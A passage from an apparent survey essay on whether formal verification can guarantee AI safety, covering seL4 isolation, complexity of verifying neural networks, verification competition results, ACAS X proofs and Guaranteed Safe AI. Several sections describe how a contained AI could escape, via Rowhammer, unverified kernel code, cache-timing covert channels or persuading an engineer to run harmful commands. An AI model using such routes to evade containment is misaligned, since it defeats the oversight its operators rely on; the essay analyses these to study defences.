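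However, this is equally true of any ordinary computer connected to a dangerous machine. The safety of the whole system isn't in doubt either. A system that gives every program control of the motor is unsafe, since somebody could load a program that starts it immediately. An engineer who wanted to prove the system safe would change the design, most simply by withholding the capability. If the hosted program has to use the motor, the engineer can give the capability to a small trusted program that passes on requests, except requests to start the motor while the safety guard is open. The engineer then has to verify the trusted program, but not the programs that send it requests. Heiser describes a similar arrangement, in which untrusted components can communicate only through a trusted one, such as a firewall.

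The same applies to the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe. If it runs any program it receives, and those programs can call HarmHumans() directly, it is easy to prove unsafe. Their theorem shows that no algorithm can identify all the inputs that would lead to harm, but not that every powerful AI must let the programs it runs cause harm so directly.

CSER rejects the assumption, arguing that the problems people want an AI to solve aren't arbitrary and that the AI would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help with the task. This is a reasonable reply to the theorem, since a system that only runs certain kinds of program may be much easier to analyse. But a routine that is likely to finish isn't guaranteed to, and an AI that writes and runs its own code, like the assistant in Pérez-Acle's proof, will often run programs that nobody anticipated. Forbidding this would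 make the AI much less useful.

seL4 suggests a less costly restriction. Its designers put no limit on what the hosted programs can compute, but they kept the rules for passing on authority simple enough to analyse. An AI's developers could likewise allow it to run any code it writes, inside a subsystem with only the capabilities it needs. A theorem would then limit what the code could reach, even if the AI itself remained too complicated for anyone to verify.

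### What isolation leaves open

Isolation limits what a program can access but doesn't make its results correct. A payroll program with a mistake in its tax calculation will still pay people the wrong amount when it runs on seL4. Heiser mentions that the carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024. The kernel can prevent a faulty entertainment system from interfering with safety-critical software on the same computer, but its theorems don't rule out bugs in the safety-critical software itself.

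The guarantee also depends on assumptions that a hosted program may be able to attack. Heiser notes that no theorem about seL4 applies if somebody makes the hardware misbehave. One known method, Rowhammer, does this through software by accessing the same places in memory so often that data stored nearby changes. A program with ordinary bugs is unlikely to do this by accident. A superintelligence that wanted to escape might do it deliberately, or might find a mistake in the kernel's unverified code like the one in cache maintenance. Either attack would exploit a particular gap in the trusted base, which engineers can try to close, and would not depend on the halting problem.

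Even with perfect hardware, a program can have effects through the outputs it is allowed to send. A version of this problem appeared early in research on access rights. Harrison and colleagues advised users to delete trusted subjects from the access matrix before testing for safety, because those subjects could leak rights but wouldn't. Li and Tripunitara objected that an untrusted subject might still use a trusted one as an intermediary. Snyder's analysis of theft assumes that owners never hand over the right the thief wants, but it allows for an owner who is tricked into handing over another right, which the thief then uses to take the first.

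A person who reads an AI's messages may be an intermediary of this kind. Suppose an AI runs on seL4 and can only send text to an engineer, who has access to the company's servers. If the AI persuades the engineer to run a harmful command, the kernel has still enforced its rules, because the AI had permission to send the message. A trusted program between them could reject messages that are too long or contain code. But to reject exactly the messages that would lead to harm, it would need a specification of harm that accounts for how people react to what they read. The company could avoid the problem by not letting the AI send anything, but then nobody could use its answers.

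## Learned rather than written code

CompCert and seL4 have correctness proofs largely because their developers set out to prove them correct. The developers knew why each part worked, and much of the proof consisted of stating that knowledge precisely enough for a machine to check. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large trained neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and leaves no record of why any parameter has its final value. One forum writer calls the result "an uninterpreted pile of numbers" and argues that engineers can produce provably correct software only by aiming for correctness from the outset, whereas training aims only for good performance.

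Unlike CompCert and seL4, today's leading AI systems are learned rather than written. This difference answers the parity argument only if it also prevents a proof about a particular network. It could do so if the questions people ask about trained networks were undecidable, or if nobody could find the invariants that a proof would need.

### Computability and the origin of a program

Rice's theorem applies to programs regardless of where they came from. The forum writer cites it to argue that nobody can prove a nontrivial fact about an arbitrary program, and that a trained network is an arbitrary program. This argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, it means that a general checker must handle any program it receives. A trained network is arbitrary in the sense that nobody chose its details for a reason, but it is still one particular program. The five-state Turing machines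 that the Busy Beaver Challenge settled were equally arbitrary in that second sense, because they came from a list of all possible machines.

In reply to a similar objection, the writer said that a proof about one network is of little use, because developers need a method that works on whatever network their training produces. Such a method can still be much weaker than a general checker. It only has to handle networks with the architecture the developers chose, and if it gives no verdict on one network, the developers can train another.

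For standard architectures, the questions are decidable in principle. Agarwal remarks that deployed language models have a fixed context window (the longest text they can process at once) and finite numerical precision, so they are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, and someone with unlimited time could run it on all of them. This is impractical because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. But as the summing loop showed, a proof doesn't have to try every input.

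An AI agent that runs a model in a loop and saves its notes to an unlimited external memory may be Turing-complete, like ordinary software on an idealised computer.

### Worst cases compared

A decidable question can still take too long to answer, so verifying trained networks might be harder than verifying written software even though neither is impossible. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory that their hardest cases need. It has results for both kinds of program:

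| System | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does any input in a given range violate a simple property? | NP-complete |
| Program without loops | Does a stated condition hold for every input? | coNP-complete |
| Finite-state program | Does it obey a temporal specification? | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | Does it accept any input at all? | EXPSPACE-complete |

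Großmann cites the results about networks, finite-state programs and transformers as limits on verifying alignment.

The neurons in a ReLU network compute max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. When the question is whether a network violates a property, the evidence is an input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network.

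To see why finding such an input can be hard, take a logical formula made up of clauses such as "a or not b or c". The 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let each variable be an input to the network, anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The network computes one term for each clause and one for each variable:

```
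clause "a or not b or c":   max(0, b − a − c)
variable a:                 a − max(0, 2a − 1)
```

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the clause term is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The variable term is 0 if its input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive if the input lies in between. No term is negative, so their sum is 0 only when every input is 0 or 1 and together they satisfy the whole formula. A fast way to decide whether the network's output is always positive would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

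A program without loops can evaluate the same formula, and an engineer might want to prove that the result is never "true". Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no", such as a counterexample. The two labels differ only because one applies to deciding whether a violation exists and the other to deciding whether there is none. A ReLU network is itself a program without loops, since it carries out a fixed list of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero.

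Loops make ordinary programs harder to verify. A temporal specification, such as "every request eventually receives an answer", describes behaviour over time. Checking one is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying a ReLU network is no harder than this in the worst case, and probably easier.

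The result about transformers, the architecture behind most language models, looks more threatening. Attention lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. With unique hard attention, a simplified version, each position draws on only one other position, the one with the highest score. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that, for such transformers that accept or reject texts of any length, deciding whether one accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. The memory needed to decide this can therefore grow exponentially with the transformer's size.

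Their proof uses a small transformer's ability to check a very long count. Suppose the transformer accepts only texts that list all the binary numbers of a certain length in order, such as 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. At the end of each number, it uses attention to locate the end of the previous one, then checks that the count has gone up by one. An extra digit makes the transformer only slightly bigger but doubles how many numbers the text must contain. With 30 digits, the shortest text it accepts lists more than a billion numbers. The full construction produces far longer texts, so a search for an accepted text may take a very long time.

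However, the same theorem covers programs in B-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. The difficulty comes from how much these systems can express in a small space, whether a person wrote them or training found them. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct their hard-to-verify transformers by hand, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact ones.

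A deployed model also never receives a text longer than its context window. If the length of the window counts towards the size of the problem, any violation is short enough to check by running the model, so the search for one is back in NP. Verifying written programs with unlimited memory is undecidable, and so harder than every problem in the table. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that learned code is harder to verify than written code.

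Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. One of its tests consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as the network above. Trying every choice of true and false for 100 variables would take 2^100 attempts. Four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks within the time limit.

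### Interval bounds on a small network

The claim about missing invariants is more serious. In the proof about the summing loop, someone who understood the loop supplied the invariant, and nobody understands a large network in that way. But a network that passes each input once through a fixed series of layers has no loops, so a proof about it only needs statements about each layer's values that hold for every allowed input. The simplest such statements give an interval for each value, which a computer can work out from the weights.

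Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and weights that could have come from training:

```
h1  = max(0,  0.9x − 1.1y + 0.1)
h2  = max(0, −0.8x + 0.7y + 0.2)
out = h1 + h2
```

Suppose that x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the specification requires the output to be at most 1.5.

The expression inside h1 is smallest when x is 0 and y is 1, and largest when x is 1 and y is 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. Setting negative values to zero leaves h1 between 0 and 1. Similarly, the expression inside h2 lies between −0.6 and 0.9, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.9. Adding the two upper limits gives an output of at most 1.9. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it is calculated as if both neurons could reach their maximum at once.

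A verifier can do better by considering which neurons are zero:

- If h1 is 0, the output equals h2, which is at most 0.9.
- If h2 is 0, the output equals h1, which is at most 1.
- If both are positive, the output is the sum of the two expressions, 0.1x − 0.4y + 0.3, which is at most 0.4.

Every input falls under at least one of these cases, so the output is never more than 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, yet finding it takes only arithmetic and doesn't require knowing what the network is for or why it has these weights.

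But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2^300, or about 10^90. The best tools in the competition avoid most of this work by replacing intervals with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs. They divide the problem into cases only where those bounds aren't good enough.

### What verifiers have proved about trained networks

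The standard early example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the situation in the air and scores five possible advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties, each of which restricts the scores over a range of situations. They applied four properties to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which made 186 questions. Answering one originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

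The winner of the 2026 competition was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at American universities. Its results include:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | restrictions on advisories over ranges of situations | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one image don't change its classification | 18 proved, out of 18 |
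| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to one image don't change its classification | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a region around a sentence's rewordings has one classification | 418 proved and 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | the certificate is an invariant | 6 proved and 6 refuted, out of 12 |

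Many of these results prove that a property holds for a particular trained network, so the lack of a human-written explanation doesn't make such proofs impossible. Others show that a network violates a property. Such violations are harder to fix than bugs in written code, because developers usually have to retrain the network and verify it again, whereas a programmer can often correct a single line.

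The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each question about it concerns only slightly altered versions of one image, and some allow changes to just a single pixel. The vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16 but harder to verify, partly because attention is a more complicated operation than max(0, z). The designers also deliberately made that test harder by leaving out the images that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 cases as proved, but it gave ten wrong answers in other tests, so its result needs confirmation.

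The sentence classifiers come closest to the systems that worry people. They detect, for example, sentences that ask whether a chatbot is human or request medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verified network then classifies the list. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such networks could filter the inputs to larger systems. But a proof about the classifier doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording could produce numbers outside the region that the proof covers.

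The safety certificates address the problem of missing invariants, because training supplies the invariant. A controller runs in a loop in which it makes a decision, the state of the system changes, and the controller decides again. The certificate is a network that marks some states as safe. It is an invariant if every marked state obeys the safety rules and the controller's next step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. The verifier checks both conditions over the entire range of states. Nobody has to understand how the network recognises safe states, just as CompCert's checker works regardless of how unverified code found an assignment of registers. So far, the method works for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers.

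Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this limits what the network can do. One set of networks in the competition was trained to classify small photographs while keeping the verifier's bounds tight. When the classifications had to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in every pixel, two networks were compared, and the one with more proofs classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, with proofs for 66% of the images. When the allowed change was four times as large, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

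Most of these results are also less trustworthy than a proof that a small checker has confirmed. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once in more than 3,000 questions. The organisers plan to eventually require proofs that others can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its numbers. Both problems belong to the trusted base, and they affect ordinary software too.

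### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Interval methods don't require anyone to understand how a network works, but their bounds get weaker as networks get deeper. An explanation of how the network works might lead to a better proof.

A network's form can be studied separately from the way its weights came about. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) examines small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a plain-language description, without any training. It proves that 12 of 15 such networks give the correct result for every input in a stated domain, and each proof took about a minute or less. One network has over 31,000 weights and checks the final digit of 16-digit card numbers. There are 10^16 possible inputs, but the proof took a tenth of a second because it only had to follow 145 possible intermediate states.

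Another network finds the shortest distance between points on a map by repeating the same step. Its proof uses an invariant, an exact description of what the network has computed about the distances after each number of steps. The proof covers maps of any size and shows that the network fails at distances above 4,096. A third network, which finds the day of the week, was wrong by one day for every date. Changing one constant from 4 to 5 corrected it.

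These networks are lists of numbers, just like trained ones, but they are easy to verify and repair because a language model chose the numbers according to a plan. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find an equivalent plan in trained networks.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned such a plan into a proof. They trained small transformers, with a single layer of attention, to output the largest of several numbers, and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, checking every input takes about 17 million runs. But if the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it, much of the proof only has to compare numbers in pairs, of which there are 4,096. They wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of how the networks work,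 and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes the proofs shorter.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a verifier receives a network's weights and an explanation of the network, then calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it is then weak or takes a long time to calculate. Researchers can therefore use the method to test explanations as well as networks.

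The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In the example, the network might give a little attention to the smaller numbers, in amounts that follow no pattern. These small errors may usually cancel out, but a proof must either allow for all of them pushing the answer the wrong way at once or examine them individually, which makes it long again. This is the strongest form of the argument from learned code. Nothing in training favors a network that follows a simple plan exactly, and the network's deviations from the plan may have no short description. It is still an argument that proofs will be long or weak, rather than impossible, and how long depends on the network.

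Researchers have begun to apply related methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds for the attention in its first two layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far the simpler stand-in networks that researchers often use to explain a model's layers can differ from the real layers when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In the later layers, the difference was arguably too large for the explanation to mean much.

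Training one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the guaranteed limit on the difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features for a given sentence provably stayed among the most active. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Ladner and Althoff note that their verifiers don't yet scale to the whole model, and GPT-2 is far smaller than today's leading models.

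### Guarantees from the architecture

Melo and colleagues propose building AI from parts already proved aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve the guarantee of alignment. Because that guarantee comes from the architecture, developers would not have to explain a finished network.

A neural network with a finite series of layers always halts, because each layer carries out a fixed number of operations. Loops can break this guarantee. A language model generates tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which might never happen, so developers limit the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit.

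This approach asks for a guarantee that holds for any parameters training could produce. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that should output a probability but sometimes outputs a number above 1. Adding a final step that limits the output to between 0 and 1 solves the problem for any weights. Further training can't break this guarantee, just as a program running on seL4 can't break the kernel's integrity theorem.

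Few properties carry over from components to the whole system as easily as halting does. Two components of a medical AI might each recommend a drug that is safe on its own but dangerous when taken with the other. The developers would have to prove something about the components together, which requires knowing what each one does.

Melo and colleagues also propose a method that works for any network that halts. The judge function from their undecidability proof checks each output while the system is running. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default one that the judge accepts. The system therefore returns only outputs the judge accepts, even if nobody understands the network. The method resembles checking an unverified compiler's output with a verified validator. Training only has to make the network useful often enough.

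The approach then depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. If developers train another network as the judge, they have to verify that network instead. This may be easier, since a judge can be smaller than the system it checks, but the sentence classifiers show that a verifier can find many failures even in a very small network.

### Code that an AI writes

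An AI system's parameters and the code it writes are separate programs, and a proof about the code doesn't depend on the parameters. Claude Code wrote the Axon compiler's proofs, and the proof checker confirmed them without any information about the model behind Claude Code. Over two months, Claude Code also wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, but people can test and verify it like any other software. Language models can also supply the missing invariants for such code. In *ConVer* (2026), a tool that used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this purpose verified 7 of 11 difficult small programs.

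Developers can therefore sometimes avoid verifying a network by having it write a program that does the job. A railway company could ask an AI to write scheduling software and then verify the software, instead of letting the AI make each scheduling decision. This works only if an ordinary program can do the job. People train networks to recognise pedestrians in photographs because nobody knows how to write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. An AI asked to write a program that recognises pedestrians would probably train another network.

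## Open-ended environments and unspecified harm

A compiler turns one text into another, whereas an AI that runs a hospital ward or advises a government acts on people, and the results depend on how they respond. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues give this as a reason formal verification is inadequate for a superintelligence. Großmann likewise argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across "open-ended deployment conditions".

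"Open-ended" can mean several things:

- Unlimited inputs: the system may receive any of infinitely many inputs.
- Arbitrary surroundings: other programs or people may do anything, including trying to make the system fail.
- Real-world consequences: whether the system has behaved acceptably depends on what its outputs cause, and therefore on how the world works.

Proofs about ordinary software already cover unlimited inputs and arbitrary environments. CompCert's theorem covers every C program, and seL4's integrity theorem holds whatever programs a user loads. Neither theorem covers consequences outside the computer, so any difference between AI and ordinary software must come from those consequences.

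The containment proof uses only unlimited inputs. The input D, which Alfonseca and colleagues call the state of the world, is just a Turing machine together with its own input. The instruction HarmHumans() harms people whatever else is happening.

### Two ways to treat an environment

Take a program that controls a heater:

```
every minute:
    t = thermometer reading
    if t > 22: turn heater off
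    else:      turn heater on
```

Whenever the thermometer reads more than 22 degrees, the program turns the heater off. This holds for any sequence of readings, even from a broken thermometer, so a proof of it doesn't need to assume anything about the environment.

The people in the room care more about a different claim, that the room never gets hotter than 25 degrees. No proof can establish this for an arbitrary environment, because somebody might light a fire. But it follows from three assumptions:

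- The room starts at 25 degrees or less.
- Each reading is within one degree of the true temperature.
- The room warms by at most two degrees a minute with the heater on, and not at all with it off.

The program turns the heater on only when the reading is 22 or less, which means the true temperature is at most 23. The room therefore can't pass 25 degrees before the next reading. It doesn't get warmer with the heater off, so it never exceeds 25.

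A proof that assumes nothing about the program's environment holds in any environment, but it covers only what the program itself does. If an engineer adds assumptions about the environment, the proof can also cover what happens there, but the guarantee holds only while those assumptions are true.

### A theorem about avoiding collisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, which is from the same family as the ACAS Xu networks, to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft, the intruder, gets dangerously close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It is designed to keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

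ACAS X chooses its advice from a precomputed table of scores. Checking the table directly is infeasible, because it has more than 29 million regions and would produce at least half a trillion cases (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). Researchers instead worked out "safe regions", the situations in which following a given piece of advice provably prevents a collision.

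A simplified example shows how to calculate one. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react. The FAA assumes that the pilot then accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration (about 8 feet per second squared).

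- The aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 25 feet per second, and gains 39 feet.
- It takes about 2.4 seconds more to gain the other 61 feet.

With the reaction time, this comes to about 10.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the gap between them shrinks by 10,600 feet in that time. The required horizontal distance is another 500 feet, so the advice is safe when they start at least 11,100 feet apart. A pilot who climbs faster only increases the separation, so this calculation covers infinitely many possible flight paths.

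*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem for a whole encounter in this form:

> (init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that following the current advice will keep the aircraft apart from now on, without any further advice. In each round, the system either issues new advice, which must satisfy L, or does nothing ("skip"). The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star means this can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that "nocol" (no collision) holds after every possible run. So if the initial conditions hold and all the advice satisfies L, the aircraft never collide.

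Alfonseca and colleagues write that anyone deciding whether a program will do harm must simulate it and predict the consequences. The proof about ACAS X doesn't simulate any encounters. It applies to a model, not to the table inside the real system, but Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the two for the version of ACAS X current at the time. They report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the system's advice conflicted with their theorem in some cases.

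Their model assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. If the intruder in the example makes the same climb at the same time, the aircraft stay level with each other and the calculation no longer rules out a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues weakened this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will choose. They proved that the pilot has a strategy that avoids a collision whatever the intruder does, as long as the intruder's vertical acceleration never exceeds a limit c.

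They couldn't remove the limit altogether. An intruder more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft could force a collision, so a theorem without a limit would be false. The pilots also have to follow the advice. In 2002, an earlier system, TCAS, gave instructions to the crews of two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany, but one crew followed a contrary instruction from an air traffic controller and the aircraft collided.

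ACAS X therefore shows that people can prove theorems about a system's physical consequences. The model needs only a few quantities, such as distances, speeds and accelerations, and engineers know the laws of motion that relate them.

### Leaks through timing

A guarantee can also fail because the formal model behind it leaves something out. seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing leaks because the model used in the proof has no concept of time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out.

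On a real processor, one program can affect another's speed through the caches. Suppose a spy program fills part of a cache with its own data. A second program, which has access to a secret, can signal a 1 by using enough memory to push the spy's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. When the spy runs again, it times how long its data takes to load, and reads a slow load as 1 and a fast one as 0. The two programs can send a whole document this way, one bit at a time, without touching each other's memory. The theorem is still true of the model even though the secret has leaked on the real processor.

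*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) argued that operating systems must prevent such leaks, and presented a version of seL4 designed to do so. For each part of the processor that retains traces of recent activity, the kernel must either give each program its own share or clear the part before switching programs. It must also wait until a fixed time to start the next program, because the time taken to clear a cache may depend on what was in it.

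Many processors don't allow this. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that Ge found no instruction to clear several of the relevant parts on the Intel-type and Arm processors she tested. A kernel can sometimes displace a cache's old contents by loading other data into it. But Sison's group at UNSW Sydney found it infeasible to verify that this workaround works unless manufacturers supply an accurate model of how each cache decides what to replace.

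The group's solution was to change the hardware. With researchers at ETH Zürich, they now have a processor design, Cheshire, with an instruction that clears all the relevant parts of a processor core and waits until a set time. The design also has a larger cache that the kernel can divide flexibly and clear in sections. A written contract specifies what the hardware must do, and as of 2026 the group is still extending seL4's proofs to show that the kernel prevents timing leaks on any hardware that meets the contract.

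Here engineers could replace an unrealistic model with a better one and then build a processor to match it, but they can't redesign the people who use an AI, or the economy it operates in, to fit a proof's assumptions.

### Harm as a labelled instruction

A verified system also needs a specification, and the work of getting one right isn't finished even for seL4. Sison describes a gap between the kernel's formal specification, which its code provably implements, and the English manual that programmers read. Nobody had proved that the specification has all the properties programmers would expect from reading the manual.

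A program that makes a request called Recv, for example, waits until another program sends it a signal, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated requests in the meantime. The proof must show that none of them changes anything the waiting program relies on. Sison reports that such proofs are almost complete for a few important cases. This gap is closing because the manual already specifies fairly precisely what should happen.

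No comparable text exists for "does not harm humans". People disagree about whether offensive speech is harmful, how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to one, and whether failing to help someone counts as harming them.

This disagreement does not support the impossibility proof, because the proof treats harm as a labelled instruction, HarmHumans(). If that instruction printed a comma instead, the same proof would show that no general checker can determine which programs print a comma.

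A vague definition of harm would undermine the proof. A question can be undecidable only if every case has a correct answer. If some cases of "harm" have no correct answer, the function Harm isn't properly defined, and it makes no sense to ask whether an algorithm can compute it. The difficulty is then in defining harm rather than computing it. If harm does have a precise definition, the parity argument applies.

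Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the vagueness of harm into a separate theorem, based on information theory. Let O be the truth about what is harmful and S an AI's specification of it. H(O), the entropy of O, measures how uncertain someone is about O before seeing the specification, and I(O; S) measures how much the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's claim is that for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept outside the AI,

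> I(O; S) < H(O),

which means that a specification never captures the concept completely.

The standard inequality Young cites shows only that I(O; S) can't be greater than H(O), but Young wants to show that it is strictly smaller. By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known, so it is strictly smaller exactly when some uncertainty remains. Initial uncertainty about O doesn't guarantee this, since a written record of a coin toss can remove all uncertainty about the result. Young's conclusion is plausible for harm, but it depends on the assumption that no specification can settle every hard case.

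An incomplete specification can still be useful. A robot arm that can't exceed a certain force can't crush anyone, even though a limit on force covers very little of what "harm" means. Young recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips regardless of what the software does.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal verification to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three components:

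- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the ACAS X theorem, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on the pilots, and the specification is that no collision occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove such theorems about far more general systems. They rank world models by how much confidence each justifies. At the highest level, a guarantee would hold in every possible world, so it would need no particular assumptions about ours.

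People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, meaning the model allows several possible actions without assigning them probabilities. This works well for ACAS X, where Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder's pilot do anything within certain limits. It works badly for an AI that gives advice, because a model that lets readers do anything after reading a message allows for harm after every message, even a blank one. No AI that sends messages could then meet the specification. A useful theorem would have to assume some limit on how people react to what they read, and nobody knows a limit that is both precise and true.

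*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs can only concern symbols, not the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

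Another example is a machine that makes DNA and must never produce a harmful sequence. The critic argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* agrees that the biology is far beyond current science, but broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

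A commenter on the post replied that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Software can compare each requested sequence with a list, and engineers can verify that software without simulating anybody. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and an AI that designs new viruses would be dangerous because its designs are new.

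Dalrymple and colleagues call the objection that the world is too complex to model "fully general", since it counts equally against other ways of showing that an AI is safe. This parity argument is partly right, because anyone who infers from tests that an AI will be safe next year also assumes something about how the world works. But real-world tests include whatever a model leaves out, at least under the test conditions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models of the world, Yu (2026) concludes that a model's predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in the model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

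Harm is at least as difficult to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate, although they do offer a causal definition in an appendix. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting how likely the AI is to cause harm compared with what would happen if it did nothing. One way to write this is:

> P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. This avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway. But an AI that controls a hospital's ventilators and suddenly stops would meet the specification perfectly, because stopping is the same as doing nothing. The engineers would need to choose a different baseline, such as the ventilators continuing to run normally, and the choice depends on what the AI is for.

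Ammann directs the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical adviser. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

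ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to produce guarantees. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that many of the capabilities the machine-learning strand was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without it. Still, the new focus moves the work towards systems that are easier to specify, since proving a cryptographic library correct, for example, doesn't require a model of society.

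The programme still includes physical systems, and Ammann describes a safeguard for when a world model is wrong. A monitor compares what is happening with what the model allows, and a simple backup controller can take over if the two don't match. With ACAS X, for example, a monitor could detect that an intruder was accelerating faster than the limit c. This helps only if there is still time to act and the backup doesn't depend on the same mistaken assumption.

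### Guarantees with conditions

Großmann acknowledges Guaranteed Safe AI as a different route to safety, but objects that its guarantees "remain conditional on the chosen specification and world model". It is a strong assumption that the world model is accurate enough, especially when the environment is open and changing.

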